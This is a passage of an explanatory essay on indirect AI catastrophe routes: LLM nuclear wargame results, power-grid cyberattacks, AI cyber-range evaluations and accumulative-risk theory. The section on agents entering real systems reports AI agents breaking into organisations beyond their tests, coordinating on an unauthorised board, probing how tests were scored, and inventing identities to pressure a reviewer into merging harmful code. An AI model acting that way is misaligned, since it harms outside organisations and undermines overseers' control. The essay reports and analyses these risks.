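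The language also mattered for some models. With that same version of the game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning more often mentioned moral costs and lost lives. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the training data may explain this, but nobody outside the companies can check. In any case, it is worrying that such a superficial change could so strongly affect whether a model launches.

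The largest of these studies had less alarming results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended a nuclear attack in under 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

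Jensen and colleagues asked the models each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical situations, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies. Gemini, which gave the most consistent answers, recommended nuclear use most often.

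GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to see how much the design of the test matters.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game, no deadline | 1 of 6 sides |
| Payne | Long game with a deadline | 8 of 8 sides |
| Touchent | One choice in English, no retaliation possible, already winning | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice in a crisis written by experts | Under 2% of answers |

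The rows are not strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. But it would be a mistake to quote any of these figures as the rate at which GPT-5.2 "would" start a nuclear war.

The obvious objection is that games don't show how states would behave. Nobody dies in a game, the models are often told to win, and they act without the allies, generals and cabinet members who might restrain a real leader. Their training data also includes a great deal of strategic theory and fiction in which crises get worse. Rivera and colleagues suspect that this makes the models more aggressive, since scholars write more about how countries escalate than about how they back down. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, so even the 2% figure has no clear benchmark.

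These are good reasons not to turn the results into a probability of war. The experiments are better evidence about whether a leader could rely on a model's advice. A president who asked the same question twice might get a nuclear threat the first time and a conventional response the second. How much harm this could do depends on how much the president trusts the model, which none of these games tested.

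### Who controls a launch now

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which does not officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" may mean that officers would carry out a plan rather than that a computer would decide.

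In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is not legally binding and includes no way to check compliance. It also covers only that decision. A government could honour it and still use AI to interpret radar data, summarise intelligence and list the president's options. Most of the ways AI could cause a war without controlling weapons would therefore remain.

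The two countries took up AI again in September 2026, agreeing on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). So far they have announced no new limits on military AI. The channel could still help in a false alarm, provided someone answers within minutes and the other side believes them.

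### How many people would survive

RAND's 2025 study of AI and extinction concluded that humanity would probably survive even if an AI set off all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. According to *RAND Scientist*, a ConsumerAffairs news report on the study, the researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat.

A rough calculation shows why the explosions alone would not be enough. Suppose each warhead destroyed everything within five kilometres and none of the circles overlapped:

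12,000 × π × (5 km)² ≈ 940,000 km²

That is about 0.6% of the world's land. The share of people killed could be far higher, because more than half of humanity lives in towns and cities. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the 1962 American war plan would have killed 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China. But billions of people would be outside the blast areas, and many of them would also escape the worst of the fallout.

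The fate of survivors of a nuclear war depends largely on nuclear winter. Strong enough fires would lift soot into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which carries the soot higher. The ground below would be colder and drier for years, and harvests would fail.

Estimates of a nuclear war's effects on climate and food vary widely, even for the same war. For a war with about 100 small warheads, Maas and colleagues report a prediction that American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests would fall by 20 to 40% for five years, putting up to two billion people at risk of starvation. A 2022 study in *Nature Food*, led by Lili Xia, estimated that a war of this size would leave about 255 million people without food after two years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from such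 a war and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. Critics replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material.

Xia's team estimated that a full war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, nearly all of them through hunger. They assumed that the fires would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The actual amount would depend on how many warheads hit cities instead of missile silos, how well modern cities burn and how high the smoke rises, and no one can test any of these. Australia and New Zealand still had enough food in the team's model, which supports RAND's view that some people would survive.

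RAND's result is therefore only weak evidence against nuclear war as an indirect route to *global* catastrophe. A war that killed 285 million people would exceed Maas and colleagues' threshold nearly 300 times. It would also destroy many of the factories, ports and power stations that the survivors depended on, and could damage nuclear reactors. It is much less certain whether such a war could also be an existential catastrophe. Maas and colleagues describe some analyses in which humanity survives even the death of more than 99.99% of people, and a reply that so few survivors might slowly die out or never rebuild anything as good.

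## Disabling power grids and other infrastructure

An AI might break into the computers that run infrastructure and disable some of the same systems that a nuclear war would destroy. Axios lists a massive cyberattack on infrastructure among the ways a rogue AI could, in theory, cause a catastrophe. Power grids are much easier to reach than magma or a deep fault, because engineers already operate them remotely. Nearly every modern power or water company has an *industrial control system*, the set of computers that runs physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and switches.

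### How a blackout spreads

A grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to match what customers use from second to second. A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags. Automatic switches disconnect, or *trip*, an overloaded line to protect it, and its current immediately moves to other lines.

Suppose four identical lines bring 280 megawatts into a city. Each can safely carry 100 megawatts and is carrying 70. If one line fails, the other three carry about 93 megawatts each, which is still safe. If two fail together, the remaining two have to carry 140 each, so both trip and the city loses power, even though half of its lines were undamaged. This is a *cascading failure*, in which the failure of some parts shifts load or demand onto others and makes them fail in turn.

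Operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one large component. In this example, that rule lets each line carry up to 75 megawatts. If the grid had to survive the loss of any two lines, each could carry only 50 megawatts, leaving half the capacity unused. Few companies pay for that much spare capacity everywhere. Accidents seldom take out two important lines at once, but an attacker could try to.

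Faulty software has already contributed to a large cascading blackout. In August 2003, a bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room for more than an hour while power lines were failing, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through high voltage rather than overloaded lines. Generators help keep the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. When some generators disconnect, the voltage rises, and others may then disconnect to avoid damage.

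*Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of failures to the second. Three groups of generators in Spain, producing 355, 727 and 928 megawatts, disconnected between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Together they supplied about 8% of Spain's demand, which was 25,638 megawatts according to Digital Substation, an engineering news site. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic systems cut off customers, which helps when a grid has too little power but couldn't stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

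The investigators found many interacting technical causes, and a separate Spanish government inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack. Still, the blackout shows how much a small disturbance can disrupt a grid that is already in a bad state. It also shows that a cascade can stop before it spreads widely. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports brief disruptions in a small area of France and no significant ones in the rest of Europe.

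### Outages and destroyed equipment

Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, reports that operators had fully restored Portugal's transmission system by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00, although some early attempts to restart power stations failed. Recovery took only hours because most equipment had switched itself off before it could be damaged.

A power outage can last much longer when broken equipment has to be replaced. Large transformers, which change the voltage between parts of a grid, can weigh several hundred tonnes. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two to four years. The number of people who lose power therefore doesn't reliably indicate how long the outage will last.

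| Outage | Cause | Who lost power | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern and eastern India, 2012 | Overloaded lines | A region of about 620 million people | About a day |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | High voltage | Nearly everyone on the mainland | 12 to 16 hours |
| Berlin, 2026 | Arson on power cables | About 45,000 households | More than four days |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | Hurricane Maria | About 3.3 million people | About 11 months for the last customers |

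To cause an outage of many months, an AI would probably have to destroy equipment in many places or keep breaking into the systems during repairs. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a diesel generator using only computer commands, and the Stuxnet virus later damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. But many machines have mechanical or electrical protection that no one can switch off remotely, and no known cyberattack has destroyed large transformers across a grid.

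In 2014 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to a US government analysis, losing nine key substations on a hot day could black out the whole mainland. That would be a national emergency, but it would last for many months only if the transformers were beyond repair and replacements were unavailable. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. The operator rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and repaired the substation in 27 days.

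### Attacks on energy systems

The first confirmed blackout caused by hackers was in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the hackers broke into three regional power companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Several of them operated the equipment remotely, probably after studying the companies' networks at length. The American government later blamed Russia.

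The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid disconnected 30 substations at one company for three hours, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The whole power failure lasted nearly six hours, according to a Department of Homeland Security figure cited by ExecutiveGov, an American news site. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, describes how staff went to the substations and restored them by hand because the software was not safe to use. Two months later, all three affected companies were still working under constraints.

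In December 2016, another cyberattack disabled a transmission station near Kyiv and cut roughly a fifth of the city's power for about an hour. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to cause lasting physical damage but failed. Russian missiles and drones have since done far more harm to Ukraine's grid than either cyberattack. Ukrainians have lived through several winters of repeated blackouts with the help of imported electricity and donated equipment, and the state still functions.

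In December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats homes for almost half a million people. Some of the farms lost contact with the grid operator, but the attacks didn't interrupt the supply of electricity or heat.

In April 2026, American agencies warned of attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that directly run industrial machines (FBI, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*). In August, NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, described hackers using AI-generated tools against Siemens controllers in sectors including energy, water and food. It warned that the hackers could disrupt industrial processes, damage equipment and cause safety incidents. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure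 Security in the Era of AI, reports that the activity so far has mostly been reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.

These cases suggest that skilled labour has been one of the limits on such attacks. In 2015, it took a team of hackers to attack three companies within half an hour. An AI that could do the same work could attack many more at once if it had enough computing power and a way into each network.

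### What AI can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability on *cyber ranges*, or simulated computer networks. One imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

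AISI's second range simulates industrial control technology, which the technology news site The Decoder describes as the kind used in power plants and factories. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the office range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the office range three times. Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six on the office range could therefore be partly luck, but the industrial range had previously been unsolved.

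In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

AISI's networks are small and weakly protected, and the model starts with access to them. AISI noted in July that they still had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. A well-defended power company would have people watching for intruders and would separate its office computers from the equipment that controls the grid. Its engineers might also notice that a pump or a switch was behaving oddly.

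Independent testing in June had similar results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that leading systems could complete a substantial share of realistic attack tasks but were not yet reliable from start to finish. However, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so these results may understate what a well-funded attacker could do with it. Many small water and power companies also have much weaker defences than large utilities.

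None of the posts that AISI has listed since May announces a newer result on the industrial range, although stronger models have appeared.

### When AI agents entered real systems

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests by their developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

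A third case, in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), came from AISI's own testing. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it thought that several of the actions had nearly succeeded.

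AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. It also couldn't tell to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, this time entirely in simulation. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

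None of these accounts describes an agent reaching industrial equipment, and the tasks were already about hacking. But the accounts weaken the assumption that an AI would attack real infrastructure only if someone told it to or if it wanted to harm people. An agent might damage a water company's systems simply because they kept it from finishing its task.

### A long outage

Most essential services can manage without grid power for hours or days. Water towers may hold about a day's supply, but refilling them requires electric pumps, and the plants that treat water and sewage also need power. Hospitals have diesel generators, and American hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours without outside help. Mobile phone masts often have batteries for only a few hours. Petrol stations may have fuel in their underground tanks but no power to pump it out.

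These services also depend on one another. Hospitals need water and diesel deliveries, lorries need fuel, and repair crews need fuel and working phones to restore the grid, so an outage gets harder to end the longer it lasts. In 2011, the German parliament's technology assessment office studied a hypothetical blackout lasting weeks across several states, and concluded that within days the authorities would no longer be able to guarantee essential supplies everywhere.

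Even short outages can kill people. Researchers estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where it lasted roughly a day. Heat, failed medical equipment and delayed ambulances are plausible causes.

### Nuclear power stations without outside power

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. A large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off roughly 200 megawatts just after shutdown and about 15 megawatts after a day. Pumps have to carry that heat away, and they usually run on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, diesel generators take over. During the Iberian blackout, four Spanish reactors shut down automatically and their generators worked.

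In 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactor cores melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation.

Nuclear stations typically store about a week's worth of diesel for their backup generators, so supplies would become a problem in a long outage. In autumn 2025, the Zaporizhzhia station in Ukraine had no outside power for about a month and avoided an accident by running its generators. However, its six reactors had been shut down for years and needed little cooling, and it could still get diesel. Stations that had been running until the blackout would need more cooling, perhaps while nearby hospitals needed the same diesel. They would also have to cool their used fuel, although the water in most storage pools would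 take days or weeks to boil away.

Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, provides a rough upper estimate of the deaths. In 2006, a team led by Elisabeth Cardis at the International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that the accident might cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe by 2065. If each of the world's roughly 400 working reactors caused as many deaths, the total would be about 6.4 million, mostly spread over decades. That would pass Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe but fall far short of extinction. Most stations would probably avoid an accident that severe, because most modern reactors are built to prevent the kind of explosion and fire that Chernobyl's design allowed.

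### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

People who warn about attacks on the American grid often say that 90% of the population would die within a year. The number comes from a 2008 congressional hearing about electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that could damage electronics. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett mentioned a novel in which most Americans die after such an attack. William Graham, who chaired an official commission on the threat, replied that the country might support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a basically rural economy.

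Graham said that nobody had experience of such a loss, and he gave no model of who would die or when. His figure is close to the American population in 1860, about 31 million. The country could support more people than that without widespread grid electricity, since the population had grown to 106 million by 1920, when most homes and nearly all farms still had none.

Americans in 1920 did have millions of working horses, coal-fired railways and a great deal of practice at living that way. Their descendants have none of these on the same scale, so they couldn't simply go back to 1920. They do have much more food. A person can live on about 2,100 kilocalories a day, and a kilogram of grain provides about 3,500:

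340 million people × 2,100 kcal × 365 days ÷ 3,500 kcal per kg ≈ 74 million tonnes

The United States harvests more than 400 million tonnes of grain in a normal year, over five times as much. Most of it goes to animals, fuel and exports. The problem in the first year would be moving the grain to cities and making it edible without normal supplies of fuel and power. Timing would matter too, because stocks are much lower just before the harvest than just after.

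Puerto Rico offers some evidence of what happens in a long outage. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in the five months or so after Hurricane Maria, about 0.09% of the population. The death of 90% of Americans would be a rate a thousand times higher. Puerto Rico isn't a fair test of a national collapse, since it received food, fuel and generators from outside, and some people had power back within weeks. But the gap is so large that the 90% figure should not be used as a forecast without an explanation of why almost nothing would be repaired, rationed or imported for a year. A death toll in the millions is easier to believe.

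### Feeding people after a global loss of industry

If every country lost its industry at the same time, none could send aid to the others. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), by Jessica Moersdorf, David Denkenberger and others, estimated how this loss of industry would affect yields of maize, rice, soybean and wheat. In the first year, farmers would ration their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and global yields would fall by about 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48% below normal. Some heavily industrialised farming regions could lose up to 75% of their yields.

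In principle, that might still be enough food. A 2013 study led by Emily Cassidy found that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while 36% go to animal feed and the rest mostly to biofuel and industry. After a 48% fall, crops would still provide 52% of today's calories, nearly as much as people now eat directly, but everyone would have to give up most meat and waste much less food.

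That calculation assumes that food reaches the people who need it. Without ships and lorries, a region with a surplus couldn't feed a large city on another continent. Denkenberger and his colleagues have therefore looked at substitutes for industrial transport and tools, such as vehicles that run on gas made from wood. Europeans drove several hundred thousand of these during the Second World War. Building them would take time, and people in cities would begin to go hungry within weeks.

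A global loss of industry that lasted for years could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Extinction is much less likely, because about 700 million people already live without electricity, and poorer farmers who use little fertiliser or machinery would lose less of their harvest.

### Why a worldwide collapse would be hard

A cascading blackout can't spread worldwide, because the world has no single grid. The mainland United States has three large grids, joined by links that don't pass on most disturbances. Islands such as Iceland have grids that aren't connected to any other. An attacker would have to start a separate collapse in each grid.

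Suppose an AI attacked ten grids and had a 50% chance of bringing down each. If the attempts were independent, the chance of bringing down all ten would be

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

If all ten grids depended on the same faulty software, however, a single flaw could bring them all down, and the chance might be closer to 50%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how varied the equipment is. Power companies use machines of different ages from many manufacturers, often set up in ways that only local engineers understand, but some products are used almost everywhere. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide within hours and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Power grids kept running, and most of the affected organisations recovered within days. A deliberate attack through a shared supplier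 would be more dangerous, especially if it erased the software needed for recovery.

Manual operation helped Ukraine, but it may help less elsewhere. The Ukrainian companies still had switches that could be worked by hand and staff who knew how to use them. A highly automated company might have too few people to send to hundreds of substations, and some of its newer equipment may not run without software. Restarting would also be harder after a worldwide blackout. Spain drew power from France and Morocco to help it restart, but a country whose neighbours had also lost power would depend entirely on power stations that can start without outside electricity.

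An AI still hidden in the network after an attack could wait for repair crews to restore power and then attack again, perhaps for months. Engineers could disconnect the computers and run smaller grids by hand, which would supply less power but leave the AI with no way to reach the equipment. The AI might also need the electricity it was cutting off. To keep the whole world without power for years, it would probably have to use physical force as well as hacking to stop people from working on the equipment.

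## How smaller disruptions could combine

An AI might find it much easier to keep the world without power if governments, markets and repair crews were already struggling when the grids failed. AI could have caused many of those problems without any system planning a catastrophe.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* catastrophe results from one abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligence that seizes the world's resources to serve a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions over a long period. Society survives each one but becomes less able to recover, until a modest shock causes a collapse it can't reverse.

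Ordinary AI systems affect particular parts of society, such as banking or news, and the harm spreads through the links between those parts. A superintelligence could instead reach almost every important system quickly, and each gain, such as more computing power, would help it make the next.

In an accumulative catastrophe, AI mostly makes society more vulnerable to a shock. The trigger could come from anywhere, including a drought or a bank failure unrelated to AI. This broadens the idea of an indirect route, in which AI normally supplies the trigger or the decision.

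The distinction between decisive and accumulative risks also affects which safeguards would help. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced systems, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, because no single AI system would look like a threat to civilisation.

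### Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and phone networks. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and many people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs run separate financial systems.

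The collapse then happens in five steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once and leaves billions of people without electricity.
2. Financial markets, which were already unstable, crash.
3. Protests and riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder for governments to restore order.
4. Small faults in AI systems get worse under the strain and disrupt healthcare and communications.
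5. Governments are too busy at home to work together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The scenario depends on several feedbacks:

- **Surveillance:** citizens resist it, and governments respond with more of it.
- **Manipulation:** each successful deception makes people easier to deceive again.
- **Markets:** trading programs react to one another, which can turn a small fall in prices into a crash.
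- **Inequality:** people who can afford to adapt to AI gain most from it, so the gap widens.
- **Lost resilience:** each disruption leaves society less able to correct itself, so the next one does more damage.

The last of these matters most, because the other four could continue for decades without a collapse. But Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how strong any of the feedbacks are, and she leaves it to future research to find the thresholds at which they become critical.

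The scenario also starts with a very large shock. A blackout is unlikely to spread across three continents on its own, so the attacker would have to bring down several grids separately. A long outage on that scale might be a global catastrophe even for a healthy society. A better example would start with an ordinary shock, such as one bad harvest, and explain why a society that used to cope with it no longer could.

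### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers use three terms to explain why similar shocks can do very different amounts of damage. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) defines a *hazard* as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. *Exposure* is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them. *Vulnerability* is the set of conditions that make those people and assets more likely to suffer harm. A strong earthquake in an empty desert is a serious hazard with almost no exposure. If the same earthquake hits a city of well-built houses, exposure is high but vulnerability is low.

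An eruption the size of Tambora's would be about the same hazard today as in 1815, but roughly eight times as many people would be exposed to it. People are less vulnerable in one way, because ships can now bring grain from places where the harvest was good, but more vulnerable in another, because far more of them live in cities that depend on those ships.

A disaster needs all three, so analysts often multiply them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, uses a similar formula:

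risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The threat here is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, together with its intentions and abilities. According to the report, AI may raise all three factors at once. The formula multiplies them, so if each rose by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5³). Halving any one factor would halve the risk. For example, a water company could reduce the danger from AI hackers without doing anything about AI, by keeping pumps that its staff can work by hand. But nobody can measure the vulnerability of a whole civilisation as a single number, so the formula is more useful for finding safeguards than for calculating the risk.

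### Which hazards experts think could escalate

Stauffer and colleagues studied which hazards could grow into a global catastrophe, which they defined as the loss of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, or a change in humanity's future course, with recovery still possible. By their estimate, COVID-19 killed around 0.1%. Maas and colleagues used a much lower threshold of a million deaths. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published the Stauffer study, and one of its seven authors came from the International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations.

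The team started with 302 hazards that UNDRR and the council had catalogued. They reviewed the research on global catastrophes, held two expert consultations and used 254 survey responses. Respondents judged whether hazards could escalate, and the team ranked the hazards by the share who said yes, leaving out any with fewer than five responses. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, compared with 38 of 77 for flash floods.

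These ten had the most agreement:

| Type | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict, environmental damage from conflict |

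AI and climate change were not among the 302. Respondents pointed out the omission, and the team added both separately as processes that can create or amplify other hazards, which is close to the idea of an indirect route. For example, AI might help someone design a pathogen or make a military crisis escalate faster.

The ranking measures how many experts thought escalation was possible, not how likely or severe it would be. Small samples are also unreliable. If five experts each had an even chance of saying yes, all five would do so one time in 32. Some results look odd, too. Algal blooms can poison seafood and kill fish, but the study doesn't explain how they could kill 800 million people. It says an asteroid impact could directly cause extinction, yet near-Earth objects are not in the top ten.

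The UN has since revised its catalogue. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) lists 281 hazards, including malware, power outages, supply chain failure and financial shocks, but still has no entry for AI or climate change. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) describes a new section on multi-hazard context, which may be a more useful change for studying combined disasters.

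### An eruption during a trade and payments crisis

Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that a magnitude 7 eruption could leave between 1 and 2.9 billion people with less food. They don't estimate what would happen if trade and payment systems failed at the same time, so the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose a country eats 100 units of food a year. It grows 60 and imports 40 from a neighbour, which grows 100 and eats 60. An eruption cuts both harvests by 10%. The country's own harvest falls to 54. The neighbour's falls to 90, but it feeds its own people first, so its exports drop by 25%, from 40 to 30.

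In the same year, a fifth of the ships can't sail, and a cyberattack on banks stops importers from paying for 30% of what they order. Imported food has to be grown, shipped and paid for, so the shares that survive each problem multiply:

40 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8 units

Food from home and food from abroad simply add.

| Situation | Home harvest | Imports | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
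| Eruption only | 54 | 30 | 84 | 16 |
| Shipping problem only | 60 | 32 | 92 | 8 |
| Payment failure only | 60 | 28 | 88 | 12 |
| All three | 54 | 16.8 | 70.8 | 29.2 |

The three separate losses add up to 36 units, but the combined loss is only 29.2 because grain that nobody grew can't also get stuck in a port. Multiplying losses along a supply chain therefore doesn't make the combined loss larger than the sum of the separate ones.

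The danger comes from the limited reserve. If the country has 20 units of grain in store, it can get through any one of these problems, but all three together leave it 9.2 units short. If everyone shared the loss, people would eat about 9% less, which most could survive. If richer people kept eating normally, nearly a tenth of the population might have nothing.

A shortfall in one year also leaves less in reserve for the next, so losses can accumulate, as they do on a larger scale in the accumulative hypothesis. The eruption alone would use up 16 of the 20 units. If the volcanic haze cut the second harvest by another 16 units and the country hadn't refilled its stores, it would be 12 units short without any new failure.

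Other losses would only add to the total. Hot ash might kill people near the volcano, for example, but their deaths wouldn't make the grain shortage elsewhere any worse.

The payment failure is probably the least realistic part of the example. A complete outage would have to last nearly four months to block 30% of a year's payments, whereas most organisations recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within days. Governments could also guarantee the debts or trade on credit.

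A magnitude 7 eruption and a trade and payments crisis this severe would also rarely coincide. A one-in-six chance per century of such an eruption is about 0.18% a year. If such a crisis happened independently once every 20 years, the two would fall in the same year about once in 11,000 years. But the two might not be independent, because governments sometimes ban food exports when harvests fail. A hostile AI could also wait for a natural eruption and then attack the banks, which would be much easier than setting off a volcano.

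### Whether societies recover between shocks

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedbacks that make things worse. The same criticism also applies to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes people slowly losing influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. Jedlička argues that people fight back against technology that harms them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also adopt and regulate AI differently, so they probably wouldn't all weaken at once.

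This criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path allows for partial recoveries, and the citizens in her scenario do resist. But she doesn't explain what makes a recovery succeed, and their resistance only leads to more surveillance. Jedlička doesn't find the alternative reassuring, since fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

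Archaeology offers some evidence that societies adapt to repeated disruptions. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. Populations that had more frequent downturns shrank less in each one and recovered better. However, the median downturn lasted 98 years, which gave people generations to adapt. There may also be a selection effect, because a population that died out in its first crisis couldn't have more.

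Many failures also stay local, so unaffected places can help. The Iberian blackout of 2025 barely affected France, which then helped Spain restart its grid. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected than the civilisations that collapsed in the past, and she gives COVID-19 as an example of how fast a crisis can spread. The pandemic supports her point about speed, but most economies and governments recovered, so it is weak evidence that a crisis could cause permanent collapse.

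A more basic problem is that the hypothesis is hard to refute. A series of crises would seem to confirm it, but if society recovered, its supporters could call the recovery a pause. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it encourages regulators to track how harms build up. That is a good reason to monitor harms, but testing the hypothesis also requires predicting what the monitoring would find if it were true.

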